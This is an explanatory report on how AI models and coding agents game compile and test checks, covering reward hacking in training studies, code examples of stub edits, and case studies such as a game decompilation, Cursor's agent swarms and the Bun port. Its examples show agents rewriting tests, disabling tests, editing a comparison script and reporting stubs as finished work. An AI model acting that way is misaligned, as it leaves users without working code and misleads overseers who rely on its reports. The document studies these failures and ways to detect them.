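**Output length** matters because each line is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose every line has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that stops compilation. Then, with no difference in the model's competence, a three-line function compiles 97% of the time, a 50-line program 61%, and a 200-line program 13%.

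The training formula can add to this effect. The version of GRPO that Huang and colleagues present divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes one at a time. If a stub of 20 tokens and a program of 200 both compile, each token of the stub gets ten times as much reinforcement. Among programs that fail, long ones get a smaller penalty per token than short ones, so the formula favours short outputs only when they compile, as the stubs do.

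### Weak models and difficult kernels

Three studies of gaming in code are relevant to these factors. All three used rewards that checked more than compilation, and most of the gaming they describe involved copying a reference solution, changing a test or memorising answers. Their results can therefore test the general account of what speeds up gaming, but their rates and timings may not apply to stubs under a compile-only reward.

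In the work by Baronio and colleagues, a model had to write "kernels", small programs that run on a graphics processor, in Nvidia's CUDA language. Each task came with a working reference written with PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and the model's kernel had to do the same computation faster. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference, and an incorrect one scored 0.

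The team had also tried giving credit for kernels that compiled or ran, but dropped the idea. It reports, without giving figures, that the model over-optimised for those steps and produced, for instance, kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

A model that was too weak still gamed the reward without the compile credit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, often copied the PyTorch reference or wrote code that fell back on it after an error. Baronio and colleagues give an explanation similar to the GRPO example above. When a model cannot write correct kernels, gamed ones are likely to be the only outputs with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation reinforces them disproportionately.

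The team switched to QwQ-32B, a larger model with a better chance of earning the reward legitimately. In the team's evaluation before the new training, about 11% of its runs, each with eight attempts at a task, produced a correct kernel. That was enough for it to learn from, but the stronger model found shortcuts too. On tasks that required merging several operations into one kernel, it merged the trivial ones and left the expensive operation in PyTorch. The team then gave a reward of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. The team did not report gaming rates separately for the model change and the tighter checks, so it is unclear how much the stronger model contributed.

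The same experiment shows why developers are tempted to reward compilation. Many kernels needed only a small syntax fix to be correct but still scored 0, which discouraged the model from writing them. Baronio and colleagues credited these near misses indirectly by letting the model revise its kernel over four turns. Each attempt received its own score, plus 0.4 times the score of the next attempt, 0.16 times that of the one after, and so on. A kernel that failed to compile, or that only compiled, could then earn a reward only if it led to a correct one.

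### Gamed examples in the training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how the starting share affects what happens later. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target in an arithmetic puzzle. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. The training reward depended mainly on whether the test passed. The researchers separately checked whether the answer solved the original puzzle, but did not include the result in the reward.

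Only two of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to game the test. The researchers then repeated the training after fine-tuning models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2%, fewer than 200, gamed the test. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never gamed the test. During reinforcement learning, however, the gaming rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%, and they exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model had learned to game the test when trained without the fine-tuning.

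Some models were less susceptible. Llama3.1-8B hardly gamed at all even after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were gamed. In all three, gaming rose more slowly with the 5% set. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of gamed solutions affected only the speed, and the rate ended near 80% in each case. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share, but at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger ones. Every set contained some gamed solutions, so the test does not show what would have happened with clean data.

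The gamed solutions had entered the data through a common filtering step, in which the team kept every solution that passed the test, including those that had rewritten it. A developer who collects example programs and keeps those that compile would let in stubs the same way. Later training on a compile-only reward would then start with a larger share of stubs to reinforce.

The examples may also influence which shortcut a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was given o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test so that it passed, a trick that appeared in those solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to game without them, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not fully explain the difference in shortcuts.

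### Predicting when gaming takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the starting share does not fully determine the outcome of training, so a developer who measures it beforehand still can't be sure what to expect. They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming exercises from the website LeetCode, and recorded 325 training runs. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests or exploiting a loophole. In most runs, the loophole was that the model could supply its own test function. In the others, passing the few examples shown in the prompt was enough to earn the 3 points.

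The researchers defined the onset of gaming as the first training step where at least half of the rollouts gamed the task. A model that gamed more before training sometimes reached onset later than one that had gamed less. Runs with identical settings also differed, because chance determines which outputs the model samples early on.

Several training choices changed when gaming began. More rollouts per prompt could make it start earlier, as expected if a rare shortcut has to appear in a group before training can reinforce it. Starting with the easiest exercises also led to earlier gaming than many other orderings. As a possible explanation, Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the difficult exercises for late in training, when the model finds few correct solutions to compete with the gamed ones. This fits the role of task difficulty in the toy model.

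The default KL penalty had a β of 0.001, and gaming still came to dominate many runs. A correct program and a gamed one earned the same 3.5 points, so a penalty that small would have done very little to favor the correct one.

To predict the onset of gaming, the team built a simulator that doesn't use the model's weights. For each exercise, it tracks the probabilities that the model answers correctly, games the task, or does something else. It draws a batch of outcomes, scores them against each other roughly as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities, including those for exercises outside the batch. After the team fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, its predictions of the median onset for the larger model were off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs with the same settings were off by 23.5%. The team also used the simulator to help design and select exercise orderings,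 which delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings.

In the runs where passing the visible examples was enough to earn the reward, many programs that passed were wrong in ordinary ways, such as using a partly correct method. Programs with the expected answers written into them were much rarer at first but came to dominate, perhaps because they pass the examples every time. One such program, for an exercise about colouring a grid, returned fixed numbers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

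The simulator counted stubs as "something else", together with wrong answers and code that did not compile. An empty function that compiled but failed the tests earned 0.5 points. Under a compile-only reward it would have earned full marks on every exercise, without the model having to discover a loophole. Genuine attempts would also have earned full marks more often, since compiling is easier than passing tests. Whether gaming would have started earlier or later therefore depends on how often the model wrote stubs at the start, which Deng and colleagues did not measure.

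## How a deployed agent gets a build to pass without doing the task

A deployed coding agent's weights usually stay fixed, so a passing build no longer makes the agent more likely to write stubs on later tasks. It can still submit a stub, though. In a common setup, the harness sends each compiler error back to the agent, which revises its code until the build passes or it runs out of attempts. The harness accepts the first version that compiles, even if that version is a stub.

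Error messages can make an agent more likely to write a stub. A message names the line where the compiler failed, and deleting that line is often the quickest way to clear it. A real repair may increase the number of errors at first. Correcting a misspelt import, for example, can let the compiler move on to type checking, where it may find twenty more. Replacing the whole function with a stub removes all the errors in its body at once.

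### Edits that remove an error and leave its cause

Rust has a placeholder built into the language, `todo!()`. Here the compiler rejects the first line, which misspells the field `amount`, and accepts the second:

```rust
fn total_unpaid(v: &[Invoice]) -> i64 { v.iter().filter(|i| !i.paid).map(|i| i.amout).sum() }
fn total_unpaid(v: &[Invoice]) -> i64 { todo!() }
```

The placeholder fits whatever type the function promises to return. If anything calls the function, the program stops with the message "not yet implemented".

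When the error lies in a call whose result nothing else uses, the agent can delete the call or turn it into a comment. In this Java example, the firm has switched to a new mail library that has no method called `sendReminder`:

```java
mailer.sendReminder(invoice);       // rejected
// mailer.sendReminder(invoice);    // accepted
```

The program then runs without an error, and customers stop getting reminders.

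An agent can also weaken a type until the code fits it. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, has a type called `any` that switches off type checking for a value:

```typescript
const due: number = invoice.amount;    // rejected: amount is text
const due: any = invoice.amount;       // accepted
```

If the first invoice holds the text "40", adding it to a total of 0 gives the text "040", and a second invoice of "30" turns that into "04030".

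Some languages let a programmer suppress an error directly. The comment in the first line below tells the TypeScript compiler to ignore any error in the line after it:

```typescript
// @ts-ignore
sendReminder(invoice.custmer);
```

The misspelt field has no value when the program runs, so the reminder has no recipient. Something similar can be done less obviously in Java. The Java compiler requires code to deal with certain failures, such as a failed write to disk, and `catch (IOException e) { }` meets that requirement by catching the failure and doing nothing about it.

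Finally, the agent can take the broken file out of the build. These two lines of TypeScript settings compile everything in a folder except one file:

```json
"include": ["src"],
"exclude": ["src/reminders.ts"]
```

This works only if no other compiled file imports the excluded one, so the agent may have to delete some calls as well.

Programmers make all these edits for good reasons too. They may use `any`, for instance, for data from a library that declares no types.

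### Four attempts at a difficult task

The effect of retrying depends on whether the agent becomes more likely to write a stub as its attempts fail. In an invented example, an honest attempt compiles 20% of the time and a stub always compiles. The agent has four attempts, and its chance of writing a stub rises from 2% on the first attempt to 10%, 30% and 60% on the next three.

On the first attempt, 2% of runs end with a stub. Of the other 98%, a fifth compile, so 19.6% of runs end with a genuine attempt that compiles. The remaining 78.4% go on to the second attempt, and so on.

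| Attempt | Runs that reach it | Chance of a stub | Runs ending in honest code | Runs ending in a stub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 19.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 10% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 56.4% | 30% | 7.9% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 60% | 2.5% | 19.0% |
| Total | | | 44.1% | 45.7% |

The other 10% of runs never compile. Every submission the harness accepts has passed the build, and slightly more than half are stubs.

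If the chance of a stub had stayed at 2%, the loop would have accepted stubs in 6% of runs and honest code in 56%, with 38% unfinished. Stubs would then make up 9% of the accepted code, the same as their share of compiling outputs in the starting distribution. Most of the extra stubs in the table come from runs that would otherwise have ended unfinished, but some come from runs where honest code would have compiled on a later attempt.

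The third and fourth attempts together add about 10 percentage points of honest code and 36 of stubs. A developer who raises the retry limit because too many runs end unfinished would see more accepted submissions and could easily miss that most of the additional ones are stubs. Stubs would be less common on an easier task. If 60% of honest attempts compiled, the same rising tendency to write stubs would produce them in only 13% of runs, because most runs would end before the tendency became strong.

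### A game that started with the wrong code

In 2026, the developer Maurice Heumann and several helpers used agents to decompile the 2009 shooter *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Decompiling means reconstructing source code from the machine instructions in a finished program. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, which quotes Heumann's own report, the project began with three worker agents and one agent that reviewed their code.

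After a month, the result looked good. IT之家's *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元*, a Chinese news report on the project, reports that about 80% of the functions were finished by then and that the game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. PlayGround.ru's *Разработчик декомпилирует оригинальную Call of Duty*, a Russian article probably about this version, described the project as moving quickly towards completion.

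Heumann, however, judged the code "semantically wrong". It was very readable, but the agents had declared functions with the wrong inputs or outputs, mixed up types and memory layouts, invented some logic and left out other parts. In one place they had replaced a simple setting lookup with something far slower. Starting a game and loading a map is a much stronger check than compilation, but it runs only some of the code, so it can miss a wrong or incomplete function that matters later in play.

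The reviewer agent did not stop this because it had no objective standard to apply, and the workers had left comments in the code that justified their changes. Heumann says these comments "effectively acted as unintentional prompt injection". Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that changes its behaviour as an instruction would. A worker that dropped part of a function and added a plausible reason could get the change approved. The team later stripped all comments from the source, which Heumann says helped a lot. It also tried to repair the first four weeks of code, which took longer than starting again would have.

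The team then replaced the reviewer's judgement with a comparison against the original game. It switched to the compiler that the game's developers had used in 2009, so that correctly reconstructed source could produce the same machine instructions. A script compared each rebuilt function with the original byte by byte and marked it as a pass or a fail. Addresses of other functions and of data differ between the two programs, so the script skipped those bytes and checked separately that they referred to the right things. A function containing only `return 0` would fail this check unless the original also did nothing but return zero.

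Agents soon found ways around the comparison. Some placed machine instructions directly in the source (inline assembly), which can produce the right bytes without recovering any readable code. Agents also repeatedly tried to change the script so that it skipped their function. The team banned inline assembly and similar shortcuts, and had the harness check a fingerprint of the script to detect changes.

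After almost two more months, the rebuilt source contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original. Heumann believes the remaining 16% also behave correctly, but nobody has confirmed this as a match would. IT之家 attributes the mismatches to nondeterministic features and to the linker, the tool that joins the compiled pieces.

The account comes from Heumann alone, and outsiders cannot check it because he is keeping the code private for copyright reasons. He gives no count of functions with missing logic, and many of the early faults may have been ordinary mistakes. Between the two phases, the team not only added the comparison but also started afresh, removed the comments and used other models. Still, Heumann reports that cheaper models such as OpenAI's Luna had "produced extremely bad results" before the comparison existed and did usable work afterwards. By the end, according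 to IT之家, 14 of the 16 main agents ran on Luna.

Unlike most projects, this decompilation project had an exact answer to compare against, but a match establishes only what the code does. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* says a good match should also look like something a developer of the period might plausibly have written. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* reports that the site decomp.dev suspended its public ranking of decompilation projects after people used AI to raise their percentages, often with little regard for quality.

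### Evidence from Java migration

Two benchmarks measure agents on a more common job, moving a project from Java 8 to Java 17. Old libraries and methods stop working in the newer version, so the agent has to repair the build. Both benchmarks use Maven, a Java build tool that can compile a project with or without running its tests.

In *MigrationBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 300 projects to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent succeeded on 71.67% of them when success required the project's tests to pass. When the researchers disabled the tests and required only compilation, the rate rose to 97.67%, so the compile-only check approved 78 more projects.

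That difference of 26 percentage points measures how much weaker the compile check is, not how much gaming occurred, because it also includes agents that honestly updated the code but broke something in the process. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 228 projects and, for comparison, OpenRewrite, a tool that applies fixed rewriting rules and cannot look for shortcuts. The study also required that test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, fall by no more than five percentage points.

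| Method | Compiles | Also passes tests | Also keeps coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% |

OpenRewrite has by far the largest drop between compiling and passing tests, so that drop can't be a sign of gaming. The last column is more informative. Among migrations that passed the tests, about 17% of Gemini's, 15% of GPT-4.1's and 25% of o3-mini's lost too much coverage. None of OpenRewrite's did, although it passed the tests on only about 16 projects.

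May and colleagues attribute these losses to gaming, because an agent lowers coverage when it removes a failing test or the code that the test exercises. They set the limit after classifying 50 migrations by hand. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5%, and every drop above 5% came from gaming. Many gamed migrations lowered coverage by less than the limit, so the measure misses them. It may also count some carelessness as gaming. In one of their examples, o3-mini fixed the compile errors and accepted a passing test run, but overlooked an error in the log showing that an important component was missing. The researchers do not describe the agent as having disabled anything.

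Their other two examples are clearer. Gemini 2.5 Flash excluded two failing tests in the build settings, and GPT-4.1 rewrote a test to skip itself on newer versions of Java. Liu and colleagues guard against such edits by comparing test method names before and after the migration and requiring that the number of tests does not fall.

Neither benchmark counts placeholder bodies, deleted calls or suppressed errors separately, so they give no rate for most of the edits described above. Tests cannot reveal such edits in code they never run. Liu and colleagues point out that for those lines, Maven's test command does no more than compile them. This probably applies to much ordinary software. Of the 1,214 candidate projects in which May and colleagues could measure test coverage, only 284 had tests that ran at least half of the code.

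### Unfinished work reported as done

Suppose the agent cannot get the invoice function to compile and submits `return 0`. The code and the build result are the same whether it then tells the firm "The build passes, but `totalUnpaid` still needs to be written" or just "Done". With the first message, the firm can give the remaining work to someone else, but with the second, it may tell its bank that no customer owes it money.

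Only the second message misleads, because it gives the reader a false belief about what the function does, whether or not the agent intended it. A true statement can also mislead if it leaves out enough. Someone who asked for an invoice total and hears only that the build passes will probably assume that the calculation works.

A stub that raises an error when called, such as one containing `todo!()`, shows that it is unfinished the first time anyone uses it. A stub that contains only `return 0` gives an answer that looks normal and is sometimes right. If a firm never reads the agent's messages, this difference may matter more than what the agent wrote in them.

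Harness builders influence whether an agent's warning about unfinished work reaches anyone. Liu and colleagues instructed their agent that it could finish once the build and tests passed and did not need to provide a summary. This saves money in a benchmark, where the researchers grade the code anyway, but in a deployed harness it would remove the most natural place to mention unfinished work. Code comments are an unreliable substitute. Heumann's team had good reason to strip them, but doing so would also have removed any note that a function was incomplete.

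A rule against placeholders can make matters worse if the compile check is otherwise unchanged. A harness that rejects any code containing `todo!()` but accepts `return 0` still lets stubs through, but only those that aren't marked as unfinished. The agent then gets the build accepted by replacing `todo!()` with `return 0`, without doing the work.

A better option is to let the agent stop and report that it has not finished. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes a harness that instructs the agent to give up on a function after more than ten attempts without progress. In a small trial, the developer gave the stronger Opus 4.5 seven functions that had been too difficult for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it matched five of them. The developer could do this because the harness had recorded the functions as unfinished.

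In the four-attempt example, an agent that stopped instead of writing a stub would still produce a real implementation in 44% of runs. In the other 56%, it would leave the task openly unfinished. The user would get as much working code as before and would know which tasks remained.

### Inability, instruction or habit

An agent that submits a stub may be unable to do the task, may be following instructions that make a passing build the goal, or may have learned in training to take such shortcuts. These explanations can all apply at once, but they require different remedies.

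Inability does not explain every case in which an agent writes stubs, though it seems the obvious explanation when they appear after several failures. In *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, a developer describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to build a C compiler. The prompt gave the agent a "reward signal" to raise, which was the fraction of tests that passed. This signal was only a phrase in the instructions, and nothing trained the model on it.

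The agent made good progress at first, then began to skip difficult bugs and add tests that it expected to pass. At one point 341 of 348 tests passed (98.0%), which the agent described as an excellent result. Adding 58 easy tests that passed would have raised the pass rate exactly as much as fixing one of the seven remaining failures, without improving the compiler.

When the developer pointed this out, the agent agreed to add no more tests until it had dealt with the skipped ones, and it then fixed the bugs. So it could do the work, at least with a clearer instruction and more time. Its own explanations are weaker evidence, because it wrote that it had been "lazy" and had been "gaming the reward signal" only after the developer challenged it, and a model may agree with a user who has already suggested the answer.

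The instructions seem to explain this case, since the agent did what the stated ratio rewarded and changed course when the developer changed the goal. The Java migrations are harder to explain this way, because May and colleagues told their agents that success meant making the build and tests pass, but also told them not to delete or comment out tests. Gemini excluded two tests and GPT-4.1 used a test that skipped itself. Neither broke the wording of the ban. The instruction to pass the build may explain why the agents looked for a shortcut, but they had to disregard the ban's obvious purpose to take one.

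Training may explain why they did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming in models that had received further reinforcement learning, and Khalifa and colleagues found that a small share of gamed examples could prepare a model to learn the habit later. But we can't tell from these migration runs which training examples, if any, taught the models to exclude a test. Both edits are also common in human-written projects, so a model could have learned them by imitation alone.

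A developer could separate these explanations better by giving the same model the same difficult tasks under two sets of instructions, one demanding a passing build and one allowing the agent to stop and report unfinished work. If stubs largely disappeared when stopping was allowed, the instructions would be the main cause. If stubs remained common, the developer could repeat the test on tasks the model is known to be able to do. Stubs on those tasks would point to habit, since neither inability nor pressure to pass the build could easily explain them.

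## What throughput targets add

A stub is quicker to write than working code, as well as more likely to compile. The speed matters once a harness or its builder aims for throughput, the number of accepted pieces of work per unit of time or money. For an agent that moves on to a new task after each attempt, throughput is

```
p / t
```

where p is the probability that the harness accepts an attempt and t is the time an attempt takes.

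Suppose an honest attempt at a function takes 30 minutes and compiles half the time. The agent makes two attempts an hour and gets 1 accepted. A stub takes 2 minutes and compiles 99% of the time, so an agent writing only stubs makes 30 attempts an hour and gets 29.7 accepted. Most of the gap comes from speed, because a stub is only about twice as likely to be accepted, but the agent can write fifteen in the time one honest attempt takes.

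The formula assumes that more tasks are always waiting. If the firm has only four tasks for the day, an honest agent will very probably finish them all in eight hours, so writing stubs gains nothing by the end of the day.

It also assumes that someone uses the throughput figure to train or choose the agent. A training process could reward throughput directly. A developer who tries several prompts or models for a deployed agent, and keeps whichever gets the most changes accepted per hour, also selects for high throughput.

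### How many stubs a check must catch

If a further check catches a share d of the stubs that compile and never rejects honest work, the stub-writing agent's score falls to 29.7 · (1 − d). Honest work, which scores 1, comes out ahead only if d is above 96.6%. A check that catches 90% of these stubs still leaves the stub-writing agent with about three accepted items an hour, compared with one for honest work.

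If only the acceptance rate per attempt counted, and not the time taken, the check would need to catch a much smaller share of stubs, 49%.

A penalty for caught stubs also lowers the threshold. If each one costs the agent c accepted items, honest work scores higher when

```
d > 0.966 / (1 + c)
```

The penalty can be lost time instead. If the harness blocks an agent for 30 minutes after catching a stub, the agent can write far fewer stubs, and the threshold drops to 64%.

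| What the harness counts | Share of stubs the check must catch |
|---|---|
| Acceptances per attempt, no penalty | 49% |
| Acceptances per hour, no penalty | 97% |
| Per hour, a caught stub blocks the agent for 30 minutes | 64% |
| Per hour, a caught stub costs 1 accepted item | 48% |
| Per hour, a caught stub costs 4 accepted items | 19% |
| Per hour, a caught stub costs 9 accepted items | 10% |

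With a large penalty, as in the last row, false alarms can sharply reduce an honest agent's score, so this solution is less simple than it looks. If the check wrongly flags one honest piece of work in ten, a penalty of nine items reduces the honest agent's score to zero. An agent that maximised this score would then do best to avoid any task on which the check might misfire.

### Where time pressure enters a harness

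Few harnesses state a throughput target as a formula, but time and token limits have a similar effect because they cut off long attempts and not short ones. If a 20-minute limit reduced the acceptance rate for honest work in the example from 50% to 10%, honest work would yield 0.3 items an hour, and the check would have to catch 99% of stubs.

A length penalty in training applies to tokens instead of minutes. Suppose code that compiles earns 1 point, minus 0.001 for each token the model writes. A 20-token stub then earns 0.98, and a 400-token function earns 0.6. Developers use such penalties to stop models from rambling, but they can't distinguish rambling from necessary code by checking only that it compiles.

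Quotas push agents to reach a number. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, describes running large groups of agents on one project, with "planner" agents assigning tasks to "workers". He writes that asking a planner for "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 led to much more ambitious plans. He also warns that an agent given a list of specific things to do tends to focus on those and neglect anything not listed.

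When many agents share a machine, they also slow each other's builds. Lin reports that hundreds of agents compiling at once overloaded the disk and slowed the whole system. Waiting for builds narrows the speed gap between honest work and stubs. If every build takes five minutes in a queue, and an honest attempt needs four builds while a stub needs one, the stub-writing agent's speed advantage falls from about 30 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The danger is that the system's builder responds to the queue by running fewer checks.

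Work can also queue up for human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company with what the study calls a "2x mandate". The number of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they enter the main code) rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

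The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically. According to the study, human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by routing work around them.

If stubs were spread evenly over those pull requests, perfect human reviewers would have caught at most 68% of them, well short of the 97% in the worked example. Automated reviewers may have caught others. The figures do not include a count of stubs, and some of the figures suggest that the remaining human review was fairly careful. Pull requests written by AI drew about 9% more human comments after the mandate and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines against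 41, and were merged at the same rate as others.

Open-source projects show a similar weakness even without a company mandate. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

A count of pull requests measures activity, so a threefold rise doesn't mean the company produced three times as much useful software. One of Cursor's experiments allows a better comparison, because Cursor counted the agents' changes and also tested the finished program.

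### Cursor's browser

Lin's best-known project was FastRender, a web browser that a swarm of agents wrote largely unsupervised. He had asked whether ten times the computing budget could produce ten times the "meaningful throughput".

Lin's harness at first required every commit (a saved set of changes) to be completely correct, which slowed everything down. One small error, such as a typo, could halt the system, and many agents would then leave their own tasks and get in each other's way trying to fix it. Lin therefore let agents commit code with errors. He told the developer Simon Willison in an interview that making sure every commit compiled might create a "synchronization bottleneck" (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

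Lin therefore stopped requiring each commit to compile, so that work could move faster. He removed an "integrator" agent that had controlled quality centrally, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. He also dropped a separate judge, for simplicity, after finding that agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end.

The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin says errors stayed at a small, constant rate because other agents soon fixed them, but he gives no figures. He recommends a final pass to clean up the code before release.

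His argument also works better for some faults than for others. An agent that hits a broken build has a reason to repair it. An empty function that compiles does not block anyone, so it could remain until somebody needs the missing behaviour. To address this, Lin used the instruction "No TODOs, no partial implementations", which he found worked better than reminding agents to finish their work.

Willison saw the browser load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, and he called the pages usable, if a little slow. JavaScript did not run because an agent had put it behind a switch while others were still building that part. Another agent had pulled in an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the new one. A human team might take either shortcut under the same pressure, and the agents hid neither. Lin never meant the browser for production use, but he says an early version had an architecture that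 could not grow into a full browser.

### Counting commits and testing the result

In a later project, Cursor compared an old version of its swarm with a new one by asking each to rebuild the database program SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The agents had no access to the original source code, the program itself or the internet.

Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers were known. This was a held-out check, since nobody told the agents the test suite existed. Staff also read the code and the record of each run to look for cheating.

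With Grok 4.5 as the model, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace, so it would have looked far better by commits per hour. But it also accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which arise when agents make incompatible changes to the same code, and Cursor paused it. The new swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and reached 80% on the hidden tests.

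Across the model combinations, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85% after four hours, and the old one scored between 11% and 77%. When Fable 5 did the planning and a cheaper model wrote the code, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old swarm's database had 64,305 lines and the new one's had 9,908. Ranking the swarms by line count would therefore also have put the old one ahead, although both were equally correct.

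The old swarm's extra lines and commits were mostly duplicated work and conflicting changes, so they are not evidence that it wrote stubs. The comparison shows that ranking two systems by activity can give the opposite order from ranking them by hidden test results.

Cursor changed many things between the versions. It built its own version control system, had planners record shared decisions in design documents, and gave merge conflicts to a neutral agent. It also brought back review, with several reviewers per worker, one of whom might see the worker's whole transcript and another only its output. Lin suspects that the reviews contributed a lot to the quality, but he did not test the new swarm without them, so their share of the improvement is unknown. Cursor also has a commercial interest in these results, because its customers can now run fleets of agents themselves, according to The Decoder's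 *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

### The Bun port

A project from May 2026 produced code at a similar speed under much stricter checks, and its developer caught the agents writing stubs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from Zig into Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days and made 695 commits in the busiest hour. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source.

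The agents first translated every file without compiling anything. When Sumner ran the compiler, it reported about 16,000 errors, which he used as a list of tasks. He told Claude "let's get all the crates to compile" (a crate is a Rust package). Claude took this to mean "stub out the functions with compilation errors". It also began writing long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable.

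The fastest way to get the crates to compile was to empty the functions that contained errors. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject code if it included a workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. He says the behaviour stopped within a few hours. In the decompilation project described earlier, the reviewing agent had approved bad code because of comments like these.

Two reviewers, also copies of Claude, checked every change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. The project also had a large existing test suite, which Lin's browser lacked. Because the tests were written in TypeScript, they could run against both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux they made more than 1.3 million individual comparisons.

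Sumner merged the new version only after the whole test suite passed on every platform. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and he checked by hand that they were running.

Even so, 19 known regressions got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. One came from a placeholder that had compiled and passed both the review and the test suite. The Zig version stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but an agent had written 64, with a comment that the real value would be added in a later phase, and it never was. This lowered the maximum number of file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

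The contrast with the browser suggests that agents can work quickly under strict checks, at least when the tests already exist. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because Sumner also used a newer model, had a complete program to translate, and watched the agents for most of the 11 days, whereas Lin's swarm ran for a week without intervention.

### Experiments that put agents under pressure

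An agent short of time may plausibly take more shortcuts, but there is little experimental evidence for this. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a badly chosen objective, which an agent can do without any pressure, from breaking rules under pressure, which can happen even when the objective and the rules are perfectly clear. The throughput formula describes only a badly chosen objective. Testing whether pressure adds further shortcuts requires an experiment that varies only the pressure.

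Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, varied the tone of a simulated user. Their agents built prediction models over as many as 30 rounds, and after each round the user reported a score and asked for a better one. The agent's working folder contained the correct answers used to calculate that score, so the agent could raise the score by copying them. A hidden test measured real progress.

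| Tone of the user | Runs with a shortcut by round 5 | Average round of the first shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 25.0% | 19.67 |
| Medium | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| High | 75.0% | 4.08 |
| Extreme, with swearing | 41.7% | 12.17 |

Agents took shortcuts much earlier under high pressure than under low pressure, but the harshest tone partly reversed this trend. Each row covers only 12 runs, with four agents each attempting three tasks once. The messages also differed in more than pressure. One low-pressure message asked for "another clean improvement", which could itself discourage copying the answers, while the high-pressure messages told the agent to beat the current best.

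None of the messages set a deadline or a budget. When Chen and colleagues added an explicit ban on using the answers, the share of runs that took a shortcut fell from 100% to 8.3%, so instructions may matter more than tone.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a larger experiment with a preregistered analysis. Five models worked on 20 small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. Each agent was told to follow the specification, but also that the harness would accept the task only if all tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted an agent as cheating if it edited the test file or changed its program to satisfy the faulty test.

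The agents faced no added pressure, a message about repeated failure, or a threat of shutdown. The odds of cheating were 1.76 times as high under pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.093). In an unplanned analysis of the three models that cheated at all, the cheating rate was 68% with no added pressure, 86% after the message about repeated failure, and 67% under the shutdown threat.

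The effect of repeated failure fits the earlier retry example, in which an agent becomes more likely to write a stub as its attempts fail. The support is weak because Ozer and Nti chose this comparison after seeing the results. The runs without pressure are at least as informative. Two thirds of them ended in cheating, probably in part because the instructions conflicted. When one added sentence stated that the specification took priority and that the agent could report the conflict, none of 280 further runs ended in cheating.

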